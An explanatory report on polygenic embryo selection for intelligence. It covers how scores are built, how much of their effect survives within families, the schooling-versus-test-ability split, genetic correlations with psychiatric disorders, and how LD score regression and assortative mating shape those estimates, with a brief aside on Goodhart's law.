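# Genetic correlation and pleiotropy in polygenic embryo selection, and what they suggest about optimizing AI on proxies

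## What a polygenic score is and how embryos are selected by one

Polygenic embryo selection is the practice of ranking embryos from in vitro fertilization (IVF) by their polygenic scores and using the ranking to decide which embryo to transfer to the uterus. A polygenic score is a weighted sum of many DNA variants that together partly predict a trait. According to the Astral Codex Ten blog post *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, the American company Genomic Prediction announced the first baby from such a selection in 2021. That company scored embryos only for disease risk. Since the summer of 2025, parents have also been able to buy scores for intelligence.

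Suppose a couple has five embryos and chooses the one with the highest polygenic score for intelligence. Many genetic variants associated with better test results are also associated with other traits, such as body weight or the risk of a psychiatric disorder, so the chosen embryo will differ a little, on average, from its siblings in traits nobody checked. Those differences could be welcome, harmful or too small to matter.

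### Adding up a score

Two unrelated people differ at millions of places in their DNA. Most of these variants are single-letter differences, and since everyone has two copies of the genome, a person carries zero, one or two copies of any given version. A genome-wide association study (GWAS) estimates how strongly each variant is associated with a trait. *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk* (Capalbo, de Wert and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure, in which researchers read 500,000 to a million variants in each volunteer, infer millions more from their neighbors on the chromosome, and test them one at a time. For an intelligence test, they estimate whether people with more copies of a variant do better on average, and by how much. Most of the variants in a polygenic score are associated with the trait only because they sit close to some unknown stretch of DNA that affects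 it.

The score for one person, or one embryo, is then a sum:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here x is the number of copies of a variant (0, 1 or 2) and w is its weight from the GWAS. The weights are tiny. For height, one copy of a height-raising variant adds between 0.1 and 1 millimeter, so two copies add at most 2 millimeters (Porneso, 2026, *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do*).

Geneticists usually convert effects into standard deviations so that they can compare traits measured in different units, such as millimeters and test points. The standard deviation measures how widely a trait spreads around its average. For a trait that follows a bell curve, about two thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the average. IQ tests are scaled to have a standard deviation of 15 points, so an effect of 0.1 standard deviations is 1.5 IQ points.

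A toy score with three variants shows the whole mechanism. Each copy of variant A raises the test result by 0.03 standard deviations, each copy of B by 0.02 and each copy of C by 0.01. Both parents carry one copy of each, and they have three embryos. Suppose also that variant A raises the liability for some disorder by 0.02 standard deviations per copy, while B and C leave it alone. (Liability is an assumed continuous risk, which shows up as the disorder once it passes a threshold.)

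| Embryo | Copies of A | Copies of B | Copies of C | Intelligence score | Added liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.05 | 0 |

The parents pick embryo 1 for its score of 0.08, but it also has the highest liability of the three. Geneticists use the term pleiotropy when the same variant affects more than one trait, and antagonistic pleiotropy when it improves one trait and worsens another, as A does here. If C raised liability instead of A, embryo 1 would have the lowest liability of the three. You therefore can't tell much about the outcome of selection from a single variant with a bad side effect, because the outcome depends on the sum over all the variants in the score. Real scores have a great many variants. The IQ model of the company Nucleus Genomics uses about 7 million, according to Radar Digital's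 *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*.

A trait's heritability limits how well a score can predict it. Heritability is the share of the trait's variation, within a particular population, that goes with genetic differences between its members. Twin and family studies put it at about half for intelligence, lower in childhood and higher in adults. Existing scores predict much less than that. *Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs* reviews research in which they predict up to 11% of the variance in cognitive abilities among unrelated people. Newer commercial scores do better. *Within-family validation of a new polygenic predictor of general cognitive ability*, a preprint on the score sold by the company Herasight, reports 16.4% for a reasoning test in UK Biobank, a large British research database, and Nucleus reports about 19% for its own model. A share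 of 16% corresponds to a correlation of 0.4 between score and test result, so many people with high scores will have ordinary test results, and vice versa. Capalbo and colleagues attribute part of the shortfall to rare variants, which the scores leave out, and part to noise in the weights. The scores also predict less well for people without European ancestry, because most GWAS volunteers have it.

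### From egg retrieval to ranking

The patient takes hormone injections for weeks, and then a doctor removes eggs in a minor operation. The laboratory fertilizes them and lets the embryos grow for five to seven days. An embryologist then takes a few cells from each embryo's outer layer, which will become the placenta. These cells contain very little DNA, so technicians copy it many times before sequencing it, and software fills in the gaps from the parents' genomes. Herasight's announcement, *ImputePGTA*, describes a way to skip the special biopsy by reconstructing each embryo's genome from the parents' full sequences and data from a chromosome test that IVF clinics already run routinely. Once an embryo's genome is known, computing a score for any trait costs almost nothing extra.

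Couples can then choose the embryo with the lowest average disease risk, discard the high-risk embryos and pick at random among the rest, or weight several scores by how much they care about each. Choosing the embryo with the highest intelligence score is the simplest rule, but it ignores everything else on the report.

Parents often have fewer embryos to choose from than the advertising suggests. Porneso puts the ideal minimum at five embryos and thinks the method suits couples who can produce ten or more, which makes it a poor fit for the infertile couples who need IVF anyway. *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2025), an ethics committee opinion from the American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM), adds that some patients have only one embryo with normal chromosomes, and that the top-ranked embryo may fail to implant. In that case the parents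 use the next-ranked embryo, and the expected gain is smaller.

### The candidates are siblings

Embryos from one couple vary less in their scores than strangers do. Each parent passes on a random half of their DNA, so siblings differ only where a parent carries two different versions of the DNA sequence. If the parents are no more alike genetically than two random people, half of the variance in a score lies between families and half within them. The standard deviation among siblings is therefore the square root of one half, or about 0.71, of the standard deviation among strangers. When couples tend to resemble each other genetically, the within-family share is smaller.

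Siblings also share a home, whereas a GWAS normally compares strangers, who often differ in upbringing as well as DNA. Parents who did well at school pass on their variants and often keep more books at home. Ancestry groups differ in wealth for historical reasons unrelated to biology. People tend to marry others like themselves, so variants that raise ability in different ways become concentrated in the same families. All of this affects the weights, so a variant can get a positive weight without having any biological effect in the child who carries it.

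Interpreting nearly any number in this field requires distinguishing a score's population effect from its direct effect. The population effect is the score's association with a trait among unrelated people, which includes the influence of family background and mating patterns. The direct effect is the effect of a person's own DNA. Researchers estimate it by comparing relatives, for instance by checking whether the sibling with the higher score also does better on a test. Chance determines which sibling inherits which variant, so the comparison resembles a randomized experiment. Only the direct effect is useful to parents choosing between embryos, because the family background will be the same whichever one they transfer.

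King's College London's *What do polygenic scores really predict* notes that most studies have compared unrelated people, tacitly assuming that genetic differences work the same way within families. That assumption apparently fails for intelligence and schooling. *Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs* found that about half of the scores' predictive power for these traits came from differences between families, and that socioeconomic status accounted for most of that half. Scores for height and body mass index lost much less of their predictive power within families. Herasight's preprint reports a more favorable result for its own score. In 4,642 sibling pairs from UK Biobank, the association between siblings was about 88% as strong as among unrelated people.

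The two findings need not contradict each other, because they use different scores and different people. The half-and-half result also covers school achievement and years of education, where family background plausibly matters more. Still, the higher figure comes from a company with a product to sell, and the company does not fully disclose how it builds the score. It did report a similar pattern for a benchmark made from public data. A buyer should expect a prediction based on unrelated people to be less accurate for comparing embryos, by anywhere from a little to a lot.

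### A proxy at two removes

A proxy is a measurable quantity that people optimize in place of what they want. A polygenic score for intelligence is a proxy for a test result, which it predicts imperfectly, and the test result is itself a proxy for whatever the parents value. A reasoning test doesn't measure happiness or health, but Herasight's lab director told a reporter for NPR's *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (2026) that clients are "just trying to make happy, healthy kids".

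Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the tendency of a measure to become a worse guide to a goal once people optimize the measure. A school that drills pupils for an exam improves their marks faster than their learning. AI developers have the same problem when they train a model to get high scores from a program that only approximately measures good behavior.

### What is on sale in late 2026

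Orchid Health predicts only disease risk. Herasight also predicts height, body mass index, longevity and IQ, and Nucleus extends its predictions to eye color, acne and left-handedness. CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing* reported in December 2026 that Nucleus says it can screen for about 2,000 hereditary diseases in addition to its trait predictions. Testing costs up to $50,000, not including IVF. The companies told NPR that they had scored thousands of embryos for hundreds of prospective parents, and that dozens, possibly hundreds, of babies had been born so far.

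In September 2026 Nucleus published an expected IQ gap of 14.3 points for a set of ten embryos. Radar Digital notes that this is the gap between the top and bottom embryos, and that parents who would otherwise have taken an embryo at random should look at the gap between the top and the average, about 7.2 points. With five embryos, the gap between top and bottom falls to 10.8 points, which implies a gain of about 5.4 over the average. Herasight's estimate for five embryos is 6, according to Astral Codex Ten. The agreement between these estimates offers limited reassurance, because such figures come from statistical models fitted to adults. Nobody has yet tested the IQ of children chosen this way, the oldest of whom have barely started school.

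On September 11, 2026, the National Advertising Division, a self-regulatory body of the American advertising industry, recommended that Nucleus change or drop several claims. It found no adequate evidence that the company could identify which embryo would have the highest IQ as an adult. Nucleus will appeal, according to The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026).

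Professional bodies oppose clinical use of polygenic embryo screening, even for disease. Susan Klugman, then president of the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics, said in a statement carried by Medical Xpress (2024) that her organization did not recommend it. ASRM (December 2025) concluded that current evidence supports neither the screening's predictive accuracy nor its safety or clinical value, and wants it confined to supervised research. The most careful assessments do not cover selection for intelligence. ASRM's ethics committee declares the selection of nonmedical traits outside the scope of reproductive medicine and declines to discuss it, and Capalbo and colleagues also leave it out of their review.

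Researchers are split over polygenic embryo selection. The bioethicist Daphne Martschenko and the sociologist Sam Trejo object on scientific and social grounds. In *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits*, they call for regulation in the United States, where companies face hardly any, and point to Britain, Germany and France, which have banned the practice with some loopholes. A 2026 comment in *Nature Human Behaviour*, *Early-career-researcher-led best practices for social science and behavioural genetics*, criticizes the field's response to IQ selection as muted. One reason may be that some of the field's researchers work with companies that offer it. Porneso describes the discovery that colleagues and friends were behind some of the companies, and Alexander Young, a geneticist whom all sides had cited on how polygenic scores mislead, turned out to be working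 with Herasight and endorses its research.

Commentators disagree about side effects more than the evidence requires. Geneticists can estimate whether selecting for one trait also selects for another, and the statistical geneticist Sasha Gusev has pointed to such an overlap between education or IQ and anorexia. Klugman was therefore too pessimistic in telling NPR that when parents select for blue eyes, "we don't know if you are also selecting for a certain disease". Astral Codex Ten's author, who approves of the technology and declares a conflict of interest, replies that parents whose child gets into Harvard don't lament the slightly raised risk of anorexia, and that they have no more reason to worry about it in embryo selection, which only picks from the same natural variation.

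The reply has a gap, as the post's author concedes. The parents of the Harvard student are celebrating a result of both genes and upbringing, while embryo selection affects only the genetic part, which could in principle carry costs that a good upbringing hides. The author has never heard anyone seriously claim that it does. Herasight says that antagonistic pleiotropy is rare. SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos* gives the example that choosing an embryo with a low risk of schizophrenia tends to lower the risks of severe depression and bipolar disorder too. But that example concerns correlations between diseases. Parents who select on intelligence need the correlations between intelligence and each disease, and anorexia already suggests that not all of these are favorable.

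## Whether to select on years of schooling or on tested ability

A genetic correlation runs from −1 to 1 and describes how closely the genetic contributions to two traits go together. The genetic correlation between intelligence and anorexia is about 0.25 when researchers use years of schooling as a proxy for intelligence, and 0.08 when they use a test. Both figures follow from an analysis by Demange, Malanchini and colleagues (2021), who separated the genetics of schooling from the genetics of test performance. When parents buy a score for "intelligence" to select an embryo, the side effects therefore depend on which trait the developer used to set the score's weights.

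### Why geneticists count years of school

Educational attainment, in genetics, means the number of years of schooling a person has completed. Medical studies routinely ask about it because it takes only one question and the answer is cheap to collect, accurate and related to health. This is how Okbay, Wu and colleagues (2022) could assemble a GWAS of 3,037,499 people for *Polygenic prediction of educational attainment within and between families*. About 2.3 million of them were customers of the DNA-testing company 23andMe. The GWAS of test performance that Demange and colleagues used had 257,841 people.

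Studies of schooling need large samples because each genetic variant has such a small effect. In a sample of three million people, Okbay and colleagues identified 3,952 significant variants, and one more copy of a typical one is associated with 1.4 extra weeks of school. The resulting score accounts for 12–16% of the variation in schooling. In one American sample, 7% of people in the lowest tenth of scores had a college degree, compared with 71% in the highest tenth.

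The schooling score even predicts intelligence better than a score built from intelligence tests does. *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult polygenic g scores* attributes this to the schooling score's sample, which was more than ten times larger, but still calls schooling a coarse proxy for intelligence.

Years of schooling is a coarse measure because people leave school for reasons besides ability, including persistence, health, money and interest in the subject. Interests also have genetic influences of their own. *Genetic associations with educational fields* looks for variants associated with a person's field of study after removing those associated with the level reached. The years of schooling also differ from one another. In two Norwegian cohorts, *Beyond years of schooling* found the clearest genetic overlap with other traits at the step from high school into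 higher education. The weights also reflect particular school systems, mostly those of western Europe and the United States in the late twentieth and early twenty-first centuries, whereas a child from an embryo chosen today will reach university in the mid-2040s.

### Subtracting ability from schooling

Economists coined the term "non-cognitive skills" for whatever makes people of equal tested ability differ in how far they get at school. Demange and colleagues applied this idea to DNA with a method they called GWAS-by-subtraction, which used only the published results of the two GWAS.

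They first estimated how much common variants contribute to each trait and how much those contributions overlap. The genetic correlation was about 0.66, so the overlap is large but far from complete.

Next they assumed two latent factors, meaning quantities that nobody measures and that a model infers from the data. The first, Cog, accounts for all the genetic variation in test performance and for part of the variation in schooling. The second, NonCog, accounts for the rest of schooling, and the model forces it to be uncorrelated with Cog. For the genetic part of each trait, the fitted model is:

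test performance = 0.4465 × Cog

schooling = 0.2237 × Cog + 0.2565 × NonCog

Each factor has a variance of 1, so its squared coefficient is its contribution to the genetic variance in schooling. That variance is 0.2237² + 0.2565², or 0.050 + 0.066. On this account, 57% of it (the second term) comes from NonCog and so reflects something other than tested ability.

The subtraction itself happens variant by variant. Rearranging the two equations gives:

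NonCog effect = (schooling effect − 0.50 × test effect) ÷ 0.2565

A variant with an effect of 0.010 on schooling and 0.020 on test performance gets a NonCog weight of zero, because its effect on ability fully explains its effect on schooling. A variant with the same effect on schooling but none on test performance gets a weight of 0.010. A variant that improves test performance without adding any schooling gets a negative weight.

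Demange and colleagues then correlated both factors with published GWAS of other traits. The last column below is this report's calculation from their figures. Schooling is a known mixture of the two factors, so its correlation with each trait should be 0.66 times the cognitive factor's correlation plus 0.75 times the non-cognitive factor's.

| Disorder | NonCog | Cog | Schooling as a whole (implied) |
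|---|---|---|---|
| Obsessive–compulsive disorder | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| Anorexia | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| Bipolar disorder | 0.27 | −0.07 | 0.16 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.26 | −0.22 | 0.05 |
| Attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) | −0.37 | −0.37 | −0.52 |

Schooling has a near-zero correlation with schizophrenia because its two factors have substantial correlations of opposite sign. Someone who looked only at schooling would conclude that selection doesn't affect schizophrenia, but selection on tested ability should lower the liability. Both factors correlate with ADHD in the same direction, so schooling has a stronger correlation with ADHD than either factor does.

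NonCog and Cog also differ in how they correlate with personality. NonCog correlates positively with openness to experience (0.30) and, more weakly, with conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness (0.13 to 0.14), and negatively with neuroticism (−0.15). Cog's correlations with openness and neuroticism are similar, but its correlations with the other three traits are negative (−0.12 to −0.25). Selecting on a pure ability score would therefore select slightly against conscientiousness, while selecting on schooling mostly would not. NonCog is also as strongly correlated with income as Cog is (0.62 for both) and more strongly correlated with a long life (0.37 against 0.27), so parents who want a successful child may not regard it as contamination.

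### What is in the remainder

Despite its name, NonCog can include cognitive ability, because it contains everything that goes with schooling and that the tests did not pick up. Demange and colleagues found that a person's NonCog score still predicted IQ, with a coefficient of 0.17 against 0.29 for the Cog score. The review *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* attributes this to the short UK Biobank reasoning test behind the cognitive data and considers "non-cognitive skills" a misnomer to that extent. The test has 13 multiple-choice questions, and the score is the number a person gets right in two minutes. When people take it twice, their scores correlate at only 0.65.

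Several groups have since repeated the subtraction. *Collective genomic segments with differential pleiotropic patterns between cognitive dimensions and psychopathology* used the same method on slightly different data and obtained a factor with a genetic correlation of 1 with the original. Because the method and data were so similar, this is mainly a check on the software. *Genetic associations between non-cognitive skills and academic achievement over development* used a harder test, adding memory, processing speed and other tests on the cognitive side, and income and neighborhood deprivation on the schooling side. According to the preprint of that study, *Genetic contributions of noncognitive skills to academic development*, the new factors still correlated strongly with the old ones.

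*Crystallized and fluid cognitive abilities have different genetic associations with neuropsychiatric disorders* (Londono-Correa, de la Fuente and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence against the simple split of schooling into cognitive and non-cognitive parts. The study subtracted three kinds of ability from schooling instead of one: reaction time, fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) and crystallized knowledge (what a person has learned, such as vocabulary). The non-cognitive share fell from 57% to 44%. Its correlations with schizophrenia and bipolar disorder also fell, from about 0.26 to no more than 0.15, although newer data on schooling and on the disorders may account for some of that drop.

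Knowledge accounted for part of the missing correlation. Faster reactions and better reasoning correlated with lower liability to schizophrenia and bipolar disorder (−0.16 to −0.28), but knowledge, after the researchers removed speed and reasoning from it, correlated with higher liability and with openness (0.47). The journal version, Londono-Correa, de la Fuente and colleagues (2026), also reports correlations that differ in direction between abilities. Two developers could therefore both sell an "intelligence" score, one based on pattern puzzles and the other on a vocabulary test, and get different side effects. Selecting on the puzzle score should lower schizophrenia liability more.

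The remainder also reflects family circumstances. The subtraction uses population effects, so variants can get NonCog weight just because they are more common in well-off families. NonCog is more strongly correlated with neighborhood deprivation than Cog is (−0.51 against −0.32).

### How much survives between siblings

Okbay and colleagues studied about 53,000 people with a genotyped sibling and another 3,500 with both parents genotyped. They predicted each person's schooling from that person's score while controlling for the parents' scores, which isolates the direct effect. This roughly halved the score's association with schooling and, on the whole, its associations with 22 other traits, so the side effects shrink along with the benefit. A score for cognitive performance lost far less of its predictive power. *Polygenic prediction of occupational status GWAS elucidates genetic and environmental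 interplay* reports similar losses for socioeconomic traits. Among some 29,500 UK Biobank siblings, scores for occupational status lost more than half their effect, and those for education and income lost about as much.

The studies conflict on tested ability. In the British twins of *Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs*, the ability score kept 60% of its strength in childhood, 52% in adolescence and 51% at about age 25. The schooling score kept 58%, so the ability score had no advantage. Herasight reports 88% for its own ability score, which is hard to reconcile with the twin results. Each twin estimate for ability comes from only about a thousand pairs, and the statistical error on the adult figure is large enough that the true value could be anywhere from a quarter to three quarters. But the childhood and adolescent figures are also well below 88%. Together, these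 figures suggest that a test-based score keeps between half and nine tenths of its strength, and a schooling score about half.

Shrinkage is the milder problem. If every weight in a score were twice as large as it should be, the score would exaggerate the differences between embryos but still rank them correctly. It is worse if some weights are too large and others too small, because the parents may then pick a different embryo. *Family-GWAS reveals effects of environment and mating on genetic associations* combined family data from 17 cohorts and found that, for schooling, variants' direct effects and population effects correlate at only 0.69. About 48% of the variance in schooling's population effects was unrelated to direct effects, compared with about 10% for height and body mass index. Those figures cover the whole genome, where most variants have almost no effect. For the strongest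 variants, population effects are probably much closer to direct effects.

Developers would ideally build scores from direct effects alone, but family samples are still too small. In *Family genetic designs in MoBa provide insights into health and functioning*, a Norwegian study, only one of 26 significant variants for educational achievement remained significant after the researchers adjusted for the parents' DNA. The count for height also fell, from 98 to five, even though height scores hold up well between siblings, so much of the loss must come from the wider margins of error in family data.

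### Borrowing from correlated traits

Developers who want to predict test performance are short of people who have taken tests, and they make up for it with other traits. Suppose 250,000 test-takers are too few to show whether a variant affects test results, but three million people show clearly that it goes with more schooling. Because the two traits share much of their genetics, the schooling result is evidence about the test. The developer can then set the variant's weight to

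a × (estimated effect on the test) + b × (estimated effect on schooling)

where b is larger the higher the genetic correlation between the traits and the more precise the schooling estimate is compared with the test estimate. A developer can also build the two scores separately and add them up, as *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult polygenic g scores* does.

The score then predicts test results better, but it also takes on part of schooling's side effects. I made a rough calculation from Demange and colleagues' figures for a mixture of equal parts of the genetics of test performance and of schooling, each in standard deviations. The correlation with schizophrenia moves from −0.22 for test performance alone to −0.09 for the mixture, and the correlation with anorexia moves from 0.08 to 0.18. Real scores are noisier and developers use other proportions, but the direction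 is the same. Choosing b to best predict test results does nothing to limit the anorexia correlation.

Herasight left educational attainment out of its score because it performed poorly within families, but included other academic and neurological traits. The score's weights are unpublished, so outsiders cannot do this calculation for it and have to measure the side effects in people.

### Schooling, a brief test or a general factor

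Studies of years of schooling have by far the largest samples, and schooling also captures some desirable traits besides ability, such as conscientiousness and a longer life. But it is the weakest option for choosing between siblings, because about half of its association disappears when siblings are compared, much of the rest depends on how schools worked a generation ago, and it has the least favorable correlations with anorexia, obsessive-compulsive disorder, bipolar disorder and schizophrenia.

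A brief cognitive test measures something closer to what parents think they are paying for than years of schooling does, and its known genetic correlations with psychiatric disorders are mostly small or favorable. But the test is noisy, its samples are smaller, and it mixes reasoning and knowledge in a way that nobody chose with side effects in mind.

A latent general factor, inferred from what several tests have in common, reduces the noise and depends less on the quirks of any one test. It still depends on which tests are included. Londono-Correa and colleagues found that reasoning, knowledge and reaction time have genetic correlations below 0.5 with one another. They also cite earlier work in which dropping the speed tests from a general factor weakened its negative correlation with schizophrenia and strengthened its negative correlation with ADHD. Even so, a general factor built from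 a broad, published list of tests is the best of the three options for parents who want ability. Parents who mainly want their child to finish university could reasonably choose the schooling score, if they accept about half the advertised gain and a somewhat higher liability to anorexia.

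## Estimating a genetic correlation and testing whether it is real

Demange and colleagues' figure of −0.22 for tested ability and schizophrenia is a genetic correlation, as are nearly all the numbers researchers cite when they argue about the side effects of selection. A genetic correlation can arise because the same variants affect both traits, or because of how people choose partners. Parents who select among their own embryos can mostly ignore the part that comes from partner choice.

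### From covariance to correlation

The genetic correlation between traits X and Y is

genetic covariance of X and Y ÷ (genetic standard deviation of X × genetic standard deviation of Y)

The covariance is positive when people whose DNA raises X also tend to have DNA that raises Y. Dividing by the two standard deviations puts it on a scale from −1 to 1.

The couple with three variants can serve as an example again. Both parents carry one copy of each variant, so an embryo has zero, one or two copies with chances of a quarter, a half and a quarter, which gives the number of copies a variance of 0.5. Variant A adds 0.03 to intelligence and 0.02 to liability for the disorder, while B and C add 0.02 and 0.01 to intelligence only. If the three sit on different chromosomes, then over many embryos:

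genetic variance of intelligence = 0.5 × (0.03² + 0.02² + 0.01²) = 0.0007

genetic variance of liability = 0.5 × 0.02² = 0.0002

genetic covariance = 0.5 × 0.03 × 0.02 = 0.0003

The standard deviations are the square roots of the variances, 0.0265 and 0.0141, so the genetic correlation is 0.80. If C, rather than A, raises liability, the covariance drops to 0.0001 and the correlation to 0.27. The correlation is still positive, even though the embryo with the best intelligence score in this couple's actual batch of three would then have the lowest liability. A genetic correlation predicts the average over many batches, and a single couple can do better or worse than that average.

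The observed correlation, which you get by measuring the traits themselves, also includes the environment. With both traits in standard deviations, and genes and environment independent of each other,

observed correlation = √(heritability of X × heritability of Y) × genetic correlation + environmental covariance

Suppose both heritabilities are 0.5 and the genetic correlation between intelligence and some disorder is 0.3. Genes then contribute 0.15 to the observed correlation between the two. If good homes raise test results and also protect against the disorder, the environment might contribute −0.15, and a survey would find no correlation. Selecting embryos for intelligence would still raise their liability to the disorder. The argument about the Harvard student's parents could not rule out this hidden harm.

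Low heritability can also make an observed correlation much weaker than the genetic one. *Family genetic designs in MoBa provide insights into health and functioning* reports a correlation of only 0.04 between height and school test results in Norwegian children, but a genetic correlation of 0.12. Common variants account for about a third of the variance in each trait, so their contribution to the observed correlation is roughly 0.33 × 0.12, or 0.04, enough to account for all of it.

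### Comparing twins

The older way to estimate a genetic correlation uses twins. Researchers correlate one twin's value for trait X with the other twin's value for trait Y, separately for identical and fraternal pairs. Identical twins share all their DNA and fraternal twins share half of the DNA that varies between people, so the difference between the two correlations should equal half the genetic covariance. If the correlation is 0.12 in identical pairs and 0.06 in fraternal pairs, the genetic covariance is 2 × 0.06 = 0.12. The genetic correlation is this covariance divided by the square root of the product of the two heritabilities. With heritabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, it is 0.12 ÷ 0.63, or 0.19.

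*The Genetic Correlation between Height and IQ* found this kind of doubling, which is usually taken to point to genes, among 7,905 people from 2,936 families. In the same families, women with high IQs tended to have tall husbands (a correlation of 0.18), and men with high IQs tended to have tall wives (0.11). A child of a tall father and a mother with a high IQ can inherit both advantages even if no variant affects both traits.

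Twin studies also need both traits measured in the same families, which is hard to arrange for a rare disorder such as anorexia.

### The line in LD score regression

Since 2015, most published genetic correlations have come from LD score regression. It needs only the published results of two GWAS, so the two traits can be measured in different people.

Neighboring variants on a chromosome usually pass to the child together, and the method uses the resulting correlation between them, called linkage disequilibrium (LD). Because of LD, a variant's GWAS result also reflects the effects of its neighbors. A variant's LD score is the sum of its squared correlations with the variants around it. *Inferring Causal Relationships Between Risk Factors and Outcomes from Genome-Wide Association Study Data* calls this the variant's "friendliness". A variant with a high LD score is more likely to be correlated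 with one that affects the trait, so it should show a stronger association on average.

Bulik-Sullivan, Loh and colleagues (2015), in *LD Score Regression Distinguishes Confounding from Polygenicity in Genome-Wide Association Studies*, used this to separate real signal from bias in a single trait. Bias from ancestry differences should raise the test statistics about equally for variants correlated with many neighbors and variants correlated with few. In a schizophrenia GWAS, the average test statistic was 1.61, where 1 would mean no association and no bias. The fitted line had an intercept of 1.07, so bias accounted for at most about a ninth of the excess over 1.

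Bulik-Sullivan, Finucane and colleagues (2015), in *An Atlas of Genetic Correlations across Human Diseases and Traits*, extended the method to pairs of traits. For each variant they took its z-score in each GWAS (the estimated effect divided by its standard error) and multiplied the two. The product is positive if the variant appears to push both traits the same way. They then fitted a line through the products:

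expected product = LD score × genetic covariance × √(N₁N₂) ÷ M + intercept

N₁ and N₂ are the sample sizes and M is the number of variants. Suppose each GWAS has 100,000 people, M is a million, and the average product is 0.3 for variants with an LD score of 40 and 1.1 for variants with an LD score of 200. The line rises by 0.8 over 160 units, so its slope is 0.005. Multiplying the slope by M ÷ √(N₁N₂), which is 10, gives a genetic covariance of 0.05. If common variants account for 25% of the variance in one trait and 16% in the other, the genetic standard deviations are 0.5 and 0.4, and the genetic correlation is 0.05 ÷ 0.20 = 0.25.

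The intercept in this example is 0.1. People who took part in both studies would produce an intercept like this, because their shared measurement errors raise the product by the same amount at every variant. The overlap doesn't change the slope, so researchers can compare two GWAS without knowing how many participants the studies share.

The atlas covered 276 pairs of traits. It included a positive genetic correlation between anorexia and schizophrenia, even though no single variant had yet reached significance for anorexia. The method could detect this correlation because it uses all variants, including those too weak to identify individually. However, it needs larger samples than methods that use individual DNA records, and it doesn't work for populations with recently mixed ancestry. It also assumes that people choose partners at random.

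### Three ways for variants to link two traits

In horizontal pleiotropy, a variant affects both traits separately, for instance by changing how brain cells connect in a way that affects both reasoning and the risk of a disorder. In vertical pleiotropy, the variant affects one trait, which then affects the other. For example, a variant may help someone do well at school, which in turn makes them less likely to smoke. There may also be two variants, one for each trait, so close together on the chromosome that they are nearly always inherited together.

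LD score regression cannot separate these, or even establish which trait is causal. Bulik-Sullivan and colleagues point out that the genetic correlation between HDL cholesterol and heart disease might mean that HDL protects the heart, or only that variants affecting HDL also affect other blood fats that cause the disease.

Horizontal pleiotropy, vertical pleiotropy and neighboring variants all matter to a couple choosing between embryos. The difference between the two kinds of pleiotropy matters only if surroundings change. For example, a variant that prevents smoking by improving school success will do little for a child who grows up where nobody smokes. Neighboring variants matter because siblings inherit their chromosomes in long pieces, so a harmful variant next to a favorable one is almost always inherited with it. Parents select only once, so they can't wait many generations for the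 two to separate, as a plant breeder can.

Variants on different chromosomes are uncorrelated among siblings, because each chromosome passes to the child independently of the others. An embryo that gets the favorable version on chromosome 3 is no more likely than a sibling without it to get any particular version on chromosome 8.

### When partners match across traits

Mating patterns produce mainly this cross-chromosome kind of correlation. If educated people tend to marry slim people, a pattern called cross-trait assortative mating, their children inherit variants for schooling from one parent and variants for slimness from the other. After a generation or more, the two sets of variants become correlated in the population, even though no variant affects both traits.

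Border, Athanasiadis and colleagues (2022), in *Cross-trait assortative mating is widespread and inflates genetic correlation estimates*, simulated two traits with entirely separate genetics, a heritability of 0.5 each and correlations of 0.5 between partners. The true correlation between people's genetic values rose from 0 to 0.11 after one generation and 0.24 after three. LD score regression gave even higher estimates, 0.21 and 0.44, because a GWAS of one trait starts to pick up the variants for the other, with effects in the matching direction. Variants correlated with many of their neighbours pick up more of this false signal, so it raises the slope, which the method uses to estimate real overlap.

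Partner correlations across different traits are much weaker than 0.5 in real couples. In UK Biobank, Border and colleagues found a correlation of 0.33 between partners' years of education, but only −0.09 between one partner's education and the other's smoking. They therefore repeated the exercise with partner correlations from 40,697 British couples and 373,283 Danish ones. On average, mating alone could produce about 25% of the estimated genetic correlation between British traits and 29% of the correlation between psychiatric disorders. The share was 21% for anxiety and depression and 83% for alcohol use disorder and schizophrenia. The correlation between schizophrenia and bipolar disorder was much too large for mating to explain.

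The study's best-known result is that partner correlations account for 74% of the variation in genetic correlation estimates across pairs of traits. Real pleiotropy produces part of that 74%, so the figure doesn't mean that 74% of each genetic correlation is spurious. If the same variants affect body weight and body fat, and people choose partners of similar weight, then one partner's weight will also correlate with the other's body fat. Border and colleagues did find that mating on one trait alone fitted their data poorly. They also acknowledge that their projections depend on assumptions, such as mating patterns that stay constant over generations, which are probably wrong for some traits.

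Later work supports both sides. *Non-random mating patterns within and across education and mental and somatic health*, from Norway, found that partners resemble each other almost as much across different mental health conditions (a median correlation of 0.13) as within the same one (0.14), as the mating hypothesis requires. *The structure of psychiatric comorbidity without selection and assortative mating* compared more than 25,000 Norwegian children with their parents and found that psychiatric disorders group together genetically in the same way within families as between them, so mating cannot have produced that grouping. The correlations could still all be somewhat smaller within families without changing the pattern. *Genetic assortative mating for schizophrenia and bipolar disorder* found no clear sign that parents match across these two disorders, but this is weak evidence because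 the sample was small and the bipolar score did not predict bipolar disorder.

### Ancestry, parents and volunteers

Population structure means that groups within a sample differ in both ancestry and circumstances. If one region has better schools and healthier food, variants that are more common there will seem to raise schooling and lower weight. The intercept in LD score regression absorbs much of this bias. *Family-GWAS reveals effects of environment and mating on genetic associations* found that, after LD score regression adjusts for structure, direct and population effects have a correlation close to 1 for most traits. Schooling, neuroticism and depressive symptoms were among the exceptions.

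Parental effects are harder to remove. A mother's variants may influence both how much she reads to her child and what she cooks. Her child carries half of those variants, so in a GWAS the effects of her parenting appear to come from the child's own biology, and schooling and diet appear to overlap genetically.

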